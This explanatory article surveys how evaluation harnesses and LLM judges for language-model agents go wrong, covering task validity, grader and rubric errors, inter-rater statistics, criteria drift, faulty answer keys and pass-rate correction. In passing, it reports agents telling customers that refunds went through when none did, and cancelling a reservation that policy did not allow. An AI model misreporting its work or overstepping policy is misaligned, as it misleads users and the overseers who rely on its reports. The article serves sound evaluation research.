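# How evaluation harnesses for language models are tested for error: judges, rubrics and agents

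## What an evaluation harness consists of and where errors enter

An evaluation harness is software that runs an AI system through a set of tasks and scores what it does. Teams that build products on large language models use one much as other programmers use automated tests. They change a prompt or switch to a newer model, then run the harness again to see whether more tasks pass. An ordinary software test compares an output with one expected value, but a language model can phrase a right answer in many ways and may phrase it differently on the next run. The harness therefore needs some way to judge whether each answer is good enough, and it often uses a second language model to do this.

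The score therefore depends on the wording of the tasks, the code around the model and the scoring method, as well as on the model. A failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness rather than a gap in ability (El Filali and Bedar, 2026, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*), and a pass can be just as misleading.

The word "harness" has two meanings, which Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates. An evaluation harness runs the tasks, records every step, grades the results and adds them up. An agent harness is the prompts, tools and control code that let a model act over several steps, for instance by looking up an order and then changing it. It is also called a scaffold, which is less confusing. A model plus its scaffold makes an agent.

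### The task and the run

In an invented example, an online shop has an assistant that talks to customers and can issue refunds. Its builders write fifty tasks. In one, a simulated customer, usually played by another language model, wants a refund for a $60 kettle she bought twelve days ago, and the shop's policy allows refunds within thirty days. In Anthropic's vocabulary, a task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so the builders run two trials of each task, a hundred in all.

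The task itself can be faulty. For example, if a task requires a full refund for a returned $120 coffee machine, but the refund tool in the test environment rejects any amount over $100, no agent can pass. Anthropic suggests that when a leading model fails every trial out of many, the builders should suspect the task before the agent. It also advises writing a reference solution, a known working answer that passes every grader, to prove that the task can be solved.

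Ambiguity is harder to spot. τ²-bench is a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline or a phone company under a written policy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven of its airline tasks where the policy leaves no single correct answer. The maintainers revised all seven in the next version, τ³-bench, along with 22 of the other 43 airline tasks. But they did not change the policy's wording, and two of the revised tasks now depend on the same clause but have opposite expected answers.

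A task can also let an agent pass for the wrong reason. The original τ-bench included requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for these the correct final database is unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. These tasks lack what Zhu and colleagues call task validity, which requires that an agent be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The coffee machine task also fails this condition, because an agent with the ability cannot pass it.

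To run the agent on the task, the harness starts from a clean copy of the shop's database, gives the agent the customer's first message and records everything that follows in a transcript. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the run, which here means whether the database contains a refund for the kettle.

Some trials crash, perhaps because the simulated customer's connection times out, and somebody has to decide how to count them. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), which uses τ²-bench to test a training method, the benchmark leaves crashed trials out of the denominator by default. The same paper accepts a run as valid if at least 90% of its trials execute normally. In the shop example, if ten of the hundred trials crash and 72 of the other ninety pass, the pass rate is 80% with the crashes left out and 72% with them counted as failures. Leaving crashes out could make a new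 version appear to improve because it crashes more often on the hard tasks.

A transcript can also differ from the actual outcome. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 τ²-bench transcripts to see how the failed runs ended. In a little under half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent's last message claimed that it had completed the action. One agent told a customer that a $686 refund was on its way to her card, but the database had no record of it. A grader that reads only the transcript must recognize that such a claim is false without checking the database.

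### The grader

A grader is whatever assigns the score: test code, a person or a language model. Code works well when the outcome leaves a record that can be checked. For the kettle, a few lines can query the database for exactly one refund of $60 on the right order, with the same result every time and at almost no cost. Code works badly when several different answers are acceptable, and it can't be used to assess whether the assistant explained the refund clearly or stayed polite to a rude customer. People can assess these qualities, but they are slow and expensive. A language model used as a grader, called a judge, can do this work at scale by following a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. Anthropic recommends code where possible, judges where the task needs them, and people mainly to check the judges.

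Judges became common after 2023, when the short-answer tests of the time no longer covered what chat assistants could do. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 compare pairs of chatbot answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4 agreed with the human experts on 85% of the pairs where neither side called a tie, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. "Over 80% agreement" became the usual justification for replacing human graders.

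The finding was about which of two answers people prefer, which is a different question from whether a refund went through. It also depends on how much the human raters agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when raters disagree, combining their labels into one often makes judges appear to match or surpass people.

Each kind of grader has its own errors. A code grader needs a reference label, the answer it treats as correct, and that label may be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what her other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader failed the reply because it did not contain "1628", a total that included the flights she was cancelling.

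The same audit also describes a failure that the benchmark scored as a success. A customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human colleague without returning anything. The run passed because the database had not changed and the criteria did not explicitly require the return. Across four benchmarks, experts disagreed with 92 of 496 official verdicts, or 18.5%. Zhu and colleagues call the missing property outcome validity, which means that a positive result from the grader should indicate that the agent succeeded at the task. They turned both kinds of validity into a checklist for benchmark builders.

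A judge's verdicts depend on its rubric. If the shop's rubric has only the line "the assistant handled the request appropriately", the judge may pass a polite refusal on one call and fail it on the next. LiveMCPBench, another of the four audited benchmarks, has a model write new criteria for each task on every run. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same 95 tasks 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent also varied between those runs, so the rubric can't explain all of the variation in scores.

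Criteria can also be missing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a coffee brand's live ordering assistant, whose judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge often flagged mishandled order confirmations or cart contents, but no criterion covered these errors, and 113 of 114 such notes ended up under brand voice. The notes could not have blocked a release in any case, because the pass/fail check the team relied on did not use the judge's scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, that check failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

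Judges can also be too lenient. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 τ²-bench episodes, and two people labelled 120 of them. In eleven of those 120, the agent had changed the database when it should have left it alone, for example by cancelling a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, passed all eleven. The strongest model that Im tried still passed six. When that model was also given the policy document, it caught all eleven but failed most of the correct episodes.

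The problem persists with newer models. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a judge running on GPT-6 Sol accepted on average 36.7% of the code changes that had failed their tests. Some judges lean towards failing good work instead, so a team can't assume the direction of the error without measuring it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorted the cases that its judges persistently got wrong. When the judges ran on GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 such cases were good runs that they had failed, but when they ran on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were bad runs that they had passed.

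The last fault occurs when the harness reads the judge's reply. A program that looks for a field called "verdict" will find nothing if the judge writes "result". Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, used 14 models to judge feedback on students' programs and lost 9.7% of the verdicts to missing or mismatched fields. They used the judges' majority vote to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and their worst estimate was off by 14.8 percentage points. Repairing the format, without changing any judge's verdict, cut the missing verdicts to 3.5% and that error to 4.8 points.

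### Checking a judge against people

To find out how good a judge is, a team has people score some of the same outputs. Items with both kinds of verdict form a calibration set. Suppose that all hundred of the shop's trials finish, that people find 90 of them correct, and that the comparison comes out like this:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 88 | 8 | 96 |
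| Judge: fail | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

This is a confusion table. The judge and the people agree on 88 + 2 = 90 of the 100 outputs, so percent agreement is high, at 90%. Sensitivity, the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, is 88/90, or about 98%, but specificity, the share of incorrect outputs that the judge fails, is only 2/10, or 20%. The eight incorrect outputs it passed are false passes, and the two correct outputs it failed are false failures.

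A line of code that prints "pass" every time would agree with the people on all 90 correct outputs and none of the other 10, so its agreement would also be 90%. Percent agreement does not distinguish this code from the judge, because nine outputs in ten are good and anything that passes nearly every output will usually be right.

Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. It measures how far two graders agree beyond what their habits alone would produce:

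κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge passes 96% of outputs and the people pass 90%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass an output 0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4% of the time, so chance agreement is 86.8%. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0, the line of code's score, is no better than chance.

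The invented numbers are plausible. In tests by Jain and colleagues on models from 2024 to mid-2025, most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

Im reports an even starker case. People judged roughly 57% of the episodes to be correctly handled, after weighting the sample to represent all 2,160, and the judge agreed with them on 58%. The published error rates imply that the judge passed about 97% of the correctly handled episodes (its sensitivity) but rejected only about 8% of the others (its specificity). The low agreement made the problem visible in this batch. Had 90% of the episodes been correct, the same error rates would have produced agreement of about 88%, and a team could easily have put the judge into service. The judge also repeated its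 own verdict 98.2% of the time, so running it twice would not have revealed the problem.

Poor specificity can hide a large drop in quality. The shop's harness currently reports a pass rate of 96% when the true rate is 90%. Suppose a bad update cuts the true rate to 50%. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it will pass 98% of the good half and 80% of the bad half, and the harness will report 89%. The reported rate will have fallen by only seven points, although the true rate fell by forty. A reported pass rate can be corrected, within limits, if someone has first measured the judge's error rates.

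Specificity is measured on bad outputs, and good systems produce few of them. The 20% in the table is based on ten items, and its 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is about 6% to 51%. Good outputs can also be scarce. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) checked a judge on 50 answers, of which people had marked 43 wrong. The judge agreed with them on 48 of the 50 (kappa 0.83) and caught 42 of the 43 wrong answers, so it was good at spotting errors. But its sensitivity was measured on only seven correct answers. The judge accepted six of them, or 86%, and one more mistake there would have lowered that to 71%.

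Kappa suits evaluations where the same two graders score every item, as Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity*. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. Kappa also depends on how often graders give each verdict. Im's two annotators agreed on policy compliance in 65% of episodes, met to align their criteria, relabelled, and then agreed in 74%. Yet kappa stayed low, at 0.31, because both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

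How a study handles ties can also widen the gap between agreement and kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on the MT-Bench questions from 2023 and found agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of 0.38 to 0.51. Its agreement figure excludes comparisons that people had called ties. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about a third, correcting 85% for chance alone would give a kappa of roughly 0.78, so much of the difference presumably comes from how the paper handled ties.

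A team choosing a judge is safest reporting the full table, with sensitivity and specificity beside it. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for ranking judges by the average of those two rates, which is 59% for the shop's judge and 50% for the line of code, but still recommends inspecting the table. Comparing a judge with a grader that always gives the same answer is easy, and can show that the judge does no better. On policy compliance, answering "compliant" every time would have matched Im's human labels 68.8% of the time. None of the four automatic graders in the study did better, even the one with access to the benchmark's own answer key.

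### When the score goes up

The harness matters most when a team compares two versions. CORE-Bench is a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. In late 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models under common conditions, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with a scaffold called CORE-Agent at 42.22% in *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The same model scored 77.78% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* listing. Anthropic reports a final score of 95% after repairs to the grading, which had, among other errors, rejected "96.12" where the reference label was "96.124991…". The leaderboard's team checked the results and declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

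The model was the same throughout. About 36 of the 53 points seem to have come from a better scaffold, which is a real gain for anyone who uses the agent. The other 17 or so seem to have come from repairs to the grading, which made the measurement more accurate but did not improve the agent.

In that case, people investigated and published what they found. The builders of the shop's assistant have only two scores, 81% for the old version and 88% for the new one. Between the two runs, they rewrote a prompt, reworded a line of the rubric, dropped three tasks that looked broken and moved the judge to a newer model. They can't tell from the scores alone what caused the increase.

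## EvalGen and the problem of human reference labels

In the confusion table for the shop's judge, people's verdicts count as correct. When a person wrongly fails a good reply and the judge passes it, the table records a false pass by the judge. EvalGen, a tool from 2024, was meant to make automatic graders match their users' verdicts, and its user study showed how easily those verdicts change.

### How EvalGen works

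Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built EvalGen (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024) for developers who have a prompt and a batch of its outputs but no tests for them. The prompt might, for example, turn product data and customer reviews into sales descriptions. EvalGen first sends the prompt to GPT-4, which proposes pass/fail criteria such as "mentions no negative reviews" or "stays under the word limit". The developer edits the list and decides whether code or a judge should check each criterion. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them all on the outputs.

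While the checks run, the developer grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate check whose verdicts best match those grades. At the end it shows a report card with two figures, both calculated on the assumption that the developer's grades are correct. Coverage, which is the same as specificity, is the share of bad outputs that fail the checks. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that fail them, or one minus sensitivity.

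The researchers tested the selection method on two sets of outputs they had graded themselves. Using only 16 of those grades, EvalGen chose four checks for 100 product descriptions. The checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions but also failed about 20 of the 51 good ones. SPADE, an earlier tool that picks criteria without human input, needed nine checks to catch about half of the bad descriptions while failing the same share of good ones. On 84 summaries of medical conversations, the two tools performed equally, each catching only a third of the bad outputs. Letting a person choose the criteria helped in one of the two cases, and neither set of checks was good enough to use unsupervised.

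### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine developers use the tool. All nine had built products on language models. Under the study's prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. The developers had up to 40 minutes to find a set of checks they liked. Seven started from criteria, and two graded some outputs first.

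Eight of the nine developers were pleased with the criteria that GPT-4 proposed, but the group was less happy with the checks. The developers rated how far they agreed that the checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers ranged from 1 to 6 with a median of 4. The researchers attributed this mainly to the developers' uncertainty about their own criteria.

Five developers wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they had not foreseen, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied on this, they wanted to pass any output in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two also said twice that they had failed an output they did not believe was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

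People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading, a problem Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some criteria also depend on the particular outputs people see. One developer noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and only then had to decide whether an entity taken from a hashtag was acceptable. With a different model, the question might never have come up, and a new model's outputs can raise other questions that the old rubric doesn't cover.

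The study had nine participants and one simple task, and it did not measure how many grades would have changed. That is too little evidence for its conclusion that nobody can fully determine the criteria before looking at outputs. The researchers also argue, without testing it, that more time would probably not have helped, because the criteria were adapting to the outputs. They compare the process to courts refining a legal standard as new cases arrive. Still, a team that writes its rubric in advance should expect to change it.

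The damage to an evaluation can be large. Suppose the shop's builders have a labeller judge whether replies explain the refund clearly, first for fifty replies from the old version of the assistant and later for fifty from the new one. In each batch, five replies are plainly wrong and ten say that the money will arrive "in a few days" without giving a date. The labeller fails these vague replies in the first batch, but by the second she has seen so many that she passes them. The pass rate rises from 70% (35 of 50) to 90% (45 of 50), even though the assistant has not improved.

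The same labels would mislead anyone who used them to check a judge. Suppose a judge applies the later standard perfectly. It fails the ten plainly wrong replies and passes the other ninety. But the labels mark twenty replies as incorrect, so the judge's measured specificity is 50%, and the builders might spend a week trying to fix a judge that already works correctly.

The remedy is to grade some outputs first, then settle the criteria, then label everything again. One of the nine developers said the tool should make everyone look at twenty outputs before choosing criteria. The team should use those first grades to write the rubric, not as reference labels. Once the rubric is settled, the labeller grades all the outputs, old and new, in mixed order without seeing the earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues make a similar suggestion and point to teachers, who adjust a marking scheme as they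 read and then go back over the first papers.

Even if criteria never fully settle, a team can compare two versions of a model by applying the same criteria to both. When the later version exposes a gap in the rubric, the team can revise the rubric and relabel the outputs of both versions. Storing the rubric's version with each label shows which labels are out of date, and counting the labels that changed gives a measure of how much the criteria have drifted.

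### When raters disagree

Even if relabelling makes each person's labels consistent, two people can still disagree. In the EvalGen study, one developer did not want Nike extracted from "#Nike", while another wanted it extracted without the hash sign. The tool gave both developers the same check, which looked for the "#" character. This check matched the second developer's grades but not the first's, and more grading would not have fixed the mismatch because every candidate check was based on the same interpretation of the criterion.

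A team should therefore measure how well people agree with each other before it blames a judge for disagreeing with them. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people independently labelled the same 179 reasoning failures by type and agreed on 83.5% of them, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.66. Each person's kappa with the model that had made the original labels was below 0.1, so the model was clearly the outlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did no better as a replacement, and a smaller Qwen model erred in the opposite direction from the original, assigning one failure type to 13% of cases when the people assigned it to about 41%.

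When raters disagree, evaluators usually treat the majority vote as the correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong under rating indeterminacy, where a rater finds more than one answer reasonable because the instructions leave room for interpretation. Most rating forms hide this indeterminacy by requiring a single choice.

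Suppose the shop's assistant refuses a late refund by saying "As the policy clearly states, you have missed the deadline", and ten people rate whether this is rude. Each person first marks every answer they find reasonable, then picks one.

| Answers the rater finds reasonable | Raters | Picks "rude" | Picks "not rude" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "rude" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only "not rude" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
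| Both | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The raters voted seven to three for "not rude", but seven of the ten think "rude" is a reasonable reading. The shop wants to hold back any reply that at least half of its raters could reasonably call rude, so it should hold back this one.

Suppose judge A rates only "not rude" as reasonable, while judge B rates both answers as reasonable and picks "rude" when it has to choose. Only A matches the majority label. If many items in the calibration set are like this one, the team will choose A, which will let through the replies that the shop wanted to stop and that B would have held back.

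The problem can't be detected from the vote alone. If seven raters had found only "not rude" reasonable and three only "rude", the vote would also have been seven to three, but letting the reply through would have been correct. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, forced choices determine the underlying sets of reasonable answers only if the instructions tell raters what to choose when several answers apply.

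The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that, in experiments on 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with the fuller ratings. In a toxicity task from an earlier version, which used eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced-choice agreement. Mistral Small ranked seventh on that measure, although it best matched people's decisions about what to filter.

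These results depend on a simulation. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate which other answers the raters would have accepted. They varied the chance that someone who chose one answer would also have found the other reasonable, within the range that the judges showed. Until that chance reached about 20 to 30%, their own measure was nearly matched by the best forced-choice measure, which compares the judge with the whole spread of human votes and not just the majority. The 31% is a worst case, and nobody knows how common such cases are with real raters.

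The easiest fix is to write the missing instruction. The shop could add "if a reasonable customer could take the reply as rude, mark it rude", or add a "maybe" option and define when to use it. If that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every answer they find reasonable. A team that already has a large set of forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating for a small subset of the items. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, doing this for 100 items gave most of the benefit.

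### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no rule for when a judge may take over from people, which the work discussed so far does not provide. The test compares the judge with each human annotator in turn to find which better represents the other annotators. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

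Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara each label 100 of the shop's transcripts. The test first sets Ana aside and checks, for each transcript, whether her label or the judge's agrees better with Ben's and Cara's. The two tie on 80 transcripts, Ana does better on 12, and the judge does better on 8. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as Ana on 88% of the transcripts (ρ_judge), and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 92% (ρ_Ana).

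The null hypothesis, which the judge has to overturn, is

ρ_judge ≤ ρ_Ana − ε

where ε is an allowance for the fact that people cost more. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge's 88% has to be significantly above 72%, and it is (a paired t-test gives p ≈ 0.0003). With 0.1 it has to be significantly above 82%, and on 100 transcripts it isn't (p ≈ 0.09).

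The procedure then repeats the comparison with Ben set aside and with Cara set aside, and corrects for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. Ana represented her colleagues slightly better than the judge did, but with the larger allowance the judge still counted as beating her. The choice of ε can decide the result, so a team should fix it before looking at the data.

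Passing the test justifies using that judge, with that prompt, in place of one more annotator of the same kind on the same task. It doesn't show that the labels are true. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always reproduces the majority vote is optimal, so a judge that repeats every mistake the annotators share would get a perfect score. They also warn that a judge can look good when compared with weak annotators. They ask users of the test to report how well the annotators agreed with each other, and to use a smaller ε and more items if agreement was low.

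Passing on one criterion doesn't mean a model will pass on another, either. For images of skin lesions, the models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. With the right prompt, at least one of the six models passed on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was MT-Bench, whose questions were used to obtain the "over 80% agreement" figure.

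Those models date from 2024, but newer results are also mixed. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the procedure to the common case where different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether the mixed panel agrees at least about as well as the all-human panel. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Language models passed in roughly half of the real-world set-ups, and whether they passed depended most on the task.

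Even a judge that agrees well with people can produce the wrong score, because what shifts a pass rate is the balance between false passes and false failures. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) contains a clear example, with three judges and about 1,000 short answers:

| Judge | False passes | False failures | Total errors | Error in the number of passes |
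|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 77 | 154 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 86 | 73 | 159 | 13 too many |
| Qianwen | 44 | 125 | 169 | 81 too few |

All three judges agreed with the reference labels on 83% to 85% of the answers, but their estimates of the pass rate differed. GPT's estimate was exactly right, while Qianwen's was about eight percentage points too low. Combining the three judges gave an estimate about five points too low.

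All three judges were wrong on 89 of the answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a 2026 comparison of language models with specialised decision models, found the same pattern on a larger scale, with judges of both kinds agreeing with one another more than with the reference labels. Shared training, disagreement among the human raters, or conventions that nobody wrote into the rubric could explain this. The data could not separate these causes, so a label may be wrong when several judges agree against it.

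### Wrong answer keys

These problems also affect multiple-choice tests, even though each question has an answer key. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, has been a standard test of language models for years. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) had experts recheck a sample of its questions, published as MMLU-Redux. It estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contained errors, and it found errors in more than half of the virology questions checked. Some were simple mistakes, such as a key that listed C when the source gave the answer as B.

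EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of December 1, 2026, in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to search for more wrong answer keys. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve gave the same answer and the key had a different one. Yue and Vance settled 63 of these disputes and left six unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third option for the other. MMLU-Redux had already covered 34 of the 69 questions, so 29 of the errors were new.

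One question was about the purchase of an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, US net exports and GDP both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the extra spending and imports cancel out.

The 61 questions lowered each model's score by about 1.1 percentage points. They can't have changed the order of the twelve models, since all of them lost the same points. But they do lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly, and a model that had memorised the published key would gain points on these questions. Checking only the keys that the models unanimously disputed would also have missed many errors. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 of the 5,406 keys, and the models unanimously disputed only 34 of those, so this check would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

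Unanimity does not prove that a key is wrong either. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, the shared answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three benchmarks and 79% of the time on a fourth, much harder one. Faulty keys may explain some of these errors, but are unlikely to explain all of the 79%. When all the answers differ from the key, a person has good reason to recheck it, but still has to work out the correct answer.

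Many faulty questions have more than one defensible answer. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical questions without seeing how other models had answered, and a second reviewer tried to defend every key it flagged. Of the 125 flags that survived, only 22 were for simply wrong keys, while 100 were for ambiguous questions or equally good alternative answers, which is rating indeterminacy again, and three were for outdated answers. Flags survived on 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models in the study had missed, and on none of the 60 audited questions that all twelve had solved. Dropping the flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except for separating two tied models.

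Difficult tests can also have wrong reference answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be at the limit of expert knowledge, and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

Wrong answer keys also spread into the tests people use to choose judges. JudgeBench gives a judge two responses and checks whether it picks the correct one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced six of JudgeBench's faulty items to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which a language model had added answer options. In one item, the correct length was 209.1 metres, but the conversion had changed the key to 198.7. JudgeBench copied that key and paired a response of 198.7 with one of 202.7, so a judge gets credit for preferring 198.7 even though both are wrong.

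A correct label can also become wrong before the harness uses it, for instance if a loading bug swaps passes and failures. A few wrong labels matter most when labels are scarce. In the shop's calibration set, people marked only ten of the hundred outputs as incorrect. If two of those ten were actually fine, a perfect judge would have a measured specificity of 80%. The builders can recheck all ten in an afternoon. They should also recheck a random sample of the ninety that people passed, because comparing the judge's verdicts with people's labels won't reveal errors they share.

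## Correcting a pass rate for the judge's measured errors

Once human labels are reliable enough to measure how often a judge errs, a team can use those error rates to estimate the true pass rate. The standard method comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen worked out in 1978 how to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to language-model judges.

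### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let t be the true pass rate, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. Correct outputs make up a share t of the total, and the judge passes q1 of them. Incorrect outputs make up the remaining 1 − t, and the judge wrongly passes 1 − q0 of those. The pass rate it reports, p, is therefore

p = q1·t + (1 − q0)(1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

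Suppose version A of the shop's assistant handles 70% of conversations correctly, and the shop now has a better judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The judge passes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69 of the conversations. The correction gives (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.70, which is the true rate.

The raw score was only one point off because the judge wrongly failed seven of every hundred conversations and wrongly passed six, so the errors nearly cancelled. They don't cancel at other pass rates. If only 40% of conversations were handled correctly, the same judge would report 48%. It overstates the pass rate when the true rate is below two-thirds and understates it when the true rate is higher.

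The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is called Youden's index, J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad outputs equally often. J is also the share of a real improvement that appears in the raw score, so with J = 0.7, a true gain of ten points raises the reported pass rate by seven. Dividing by J restores the missing three points but enlarges the effect of any mistake in the measured error rates.

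For the shop's original judge, which caught only two of ten incorrect outputs and has a J of about 0.18, one catch more or less changes the corrected pass rate a great deal. If the judge's specificity really is 20%, the correction recovers the true pass rate of 50% from the 89% reported after the bad update. But if the judge had happened to catch three of the ten, the corrected rate would have been 68%, and if it had caught one, minus 14%.

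### The margin of error

A corrected pass rate needs a confidence interval that covers two sources of chance variation: which outputs the judge scored, and which outputs people labelled. Let n be the number of outputs that only the judge scored, and let m1 and m0 be the numbers of correct and incorrect outputs in the calibration set. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

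and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times its square root on either side of t. The first term in the brackets comes from the test set, the other two from the calibration set.

If the judge scores 1,000 of version A's conversations and people label 50 correct and 50 incorrect ones, the interval is 70% plus or minus 10.4 points. The calibration set contributes about 85% of the variance. Running the judge on unlimited further conversations would narrow the margin only to 9.6 points, so a more precise estimate requires more human labels.

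For small samples, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which here gives an interval from about 60% to 83%. When they simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. An ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the pass rate where the judge's false passes and false failures cancel.

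SkillsMP's *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for checking a judge, includes code that resamples the human labels but holds the judge's observed pass rate fixed, which leaves out the formula's first term. In its example, the judge passes 400 of 500 outputs and the corrected rate is 85%. The instructions reserve about 20 labels of each kind for the final check. With that few labels, the omission hardly matters, because the margin is about 13 points without the first term and 14 with it. But the instructions also give 78% to 92% as the range where the true rate could be, and the formula gives a range about twice as wide.

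The mix of labels also affects the interval. For a judge with both rates close to 1, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√((1 − q0)/(1 − q1))

For version A the ratio is about 0.64, so 100 labels should cover roughly 39 incorrect outputs and 61 correct ones. This cuts the margin only slightly, from 10.4 points with an even split to 10.1. If only 30% of the outputs were correct, the team would need to label about two incorrect outputs for each correct one. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first to get rough error rates.

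To choose the mix, a team needs some way other than the judge's verdicts to estimate in advance which outputs are wrong. If people look for wrong outputs only among those the judge has failed, the judge's specificity will appear perfect.

### When the judge's errors change between versions

Suppose the builders release version B. It also handles 70% of conversations correctly, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The pass rate from the judge is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.75.

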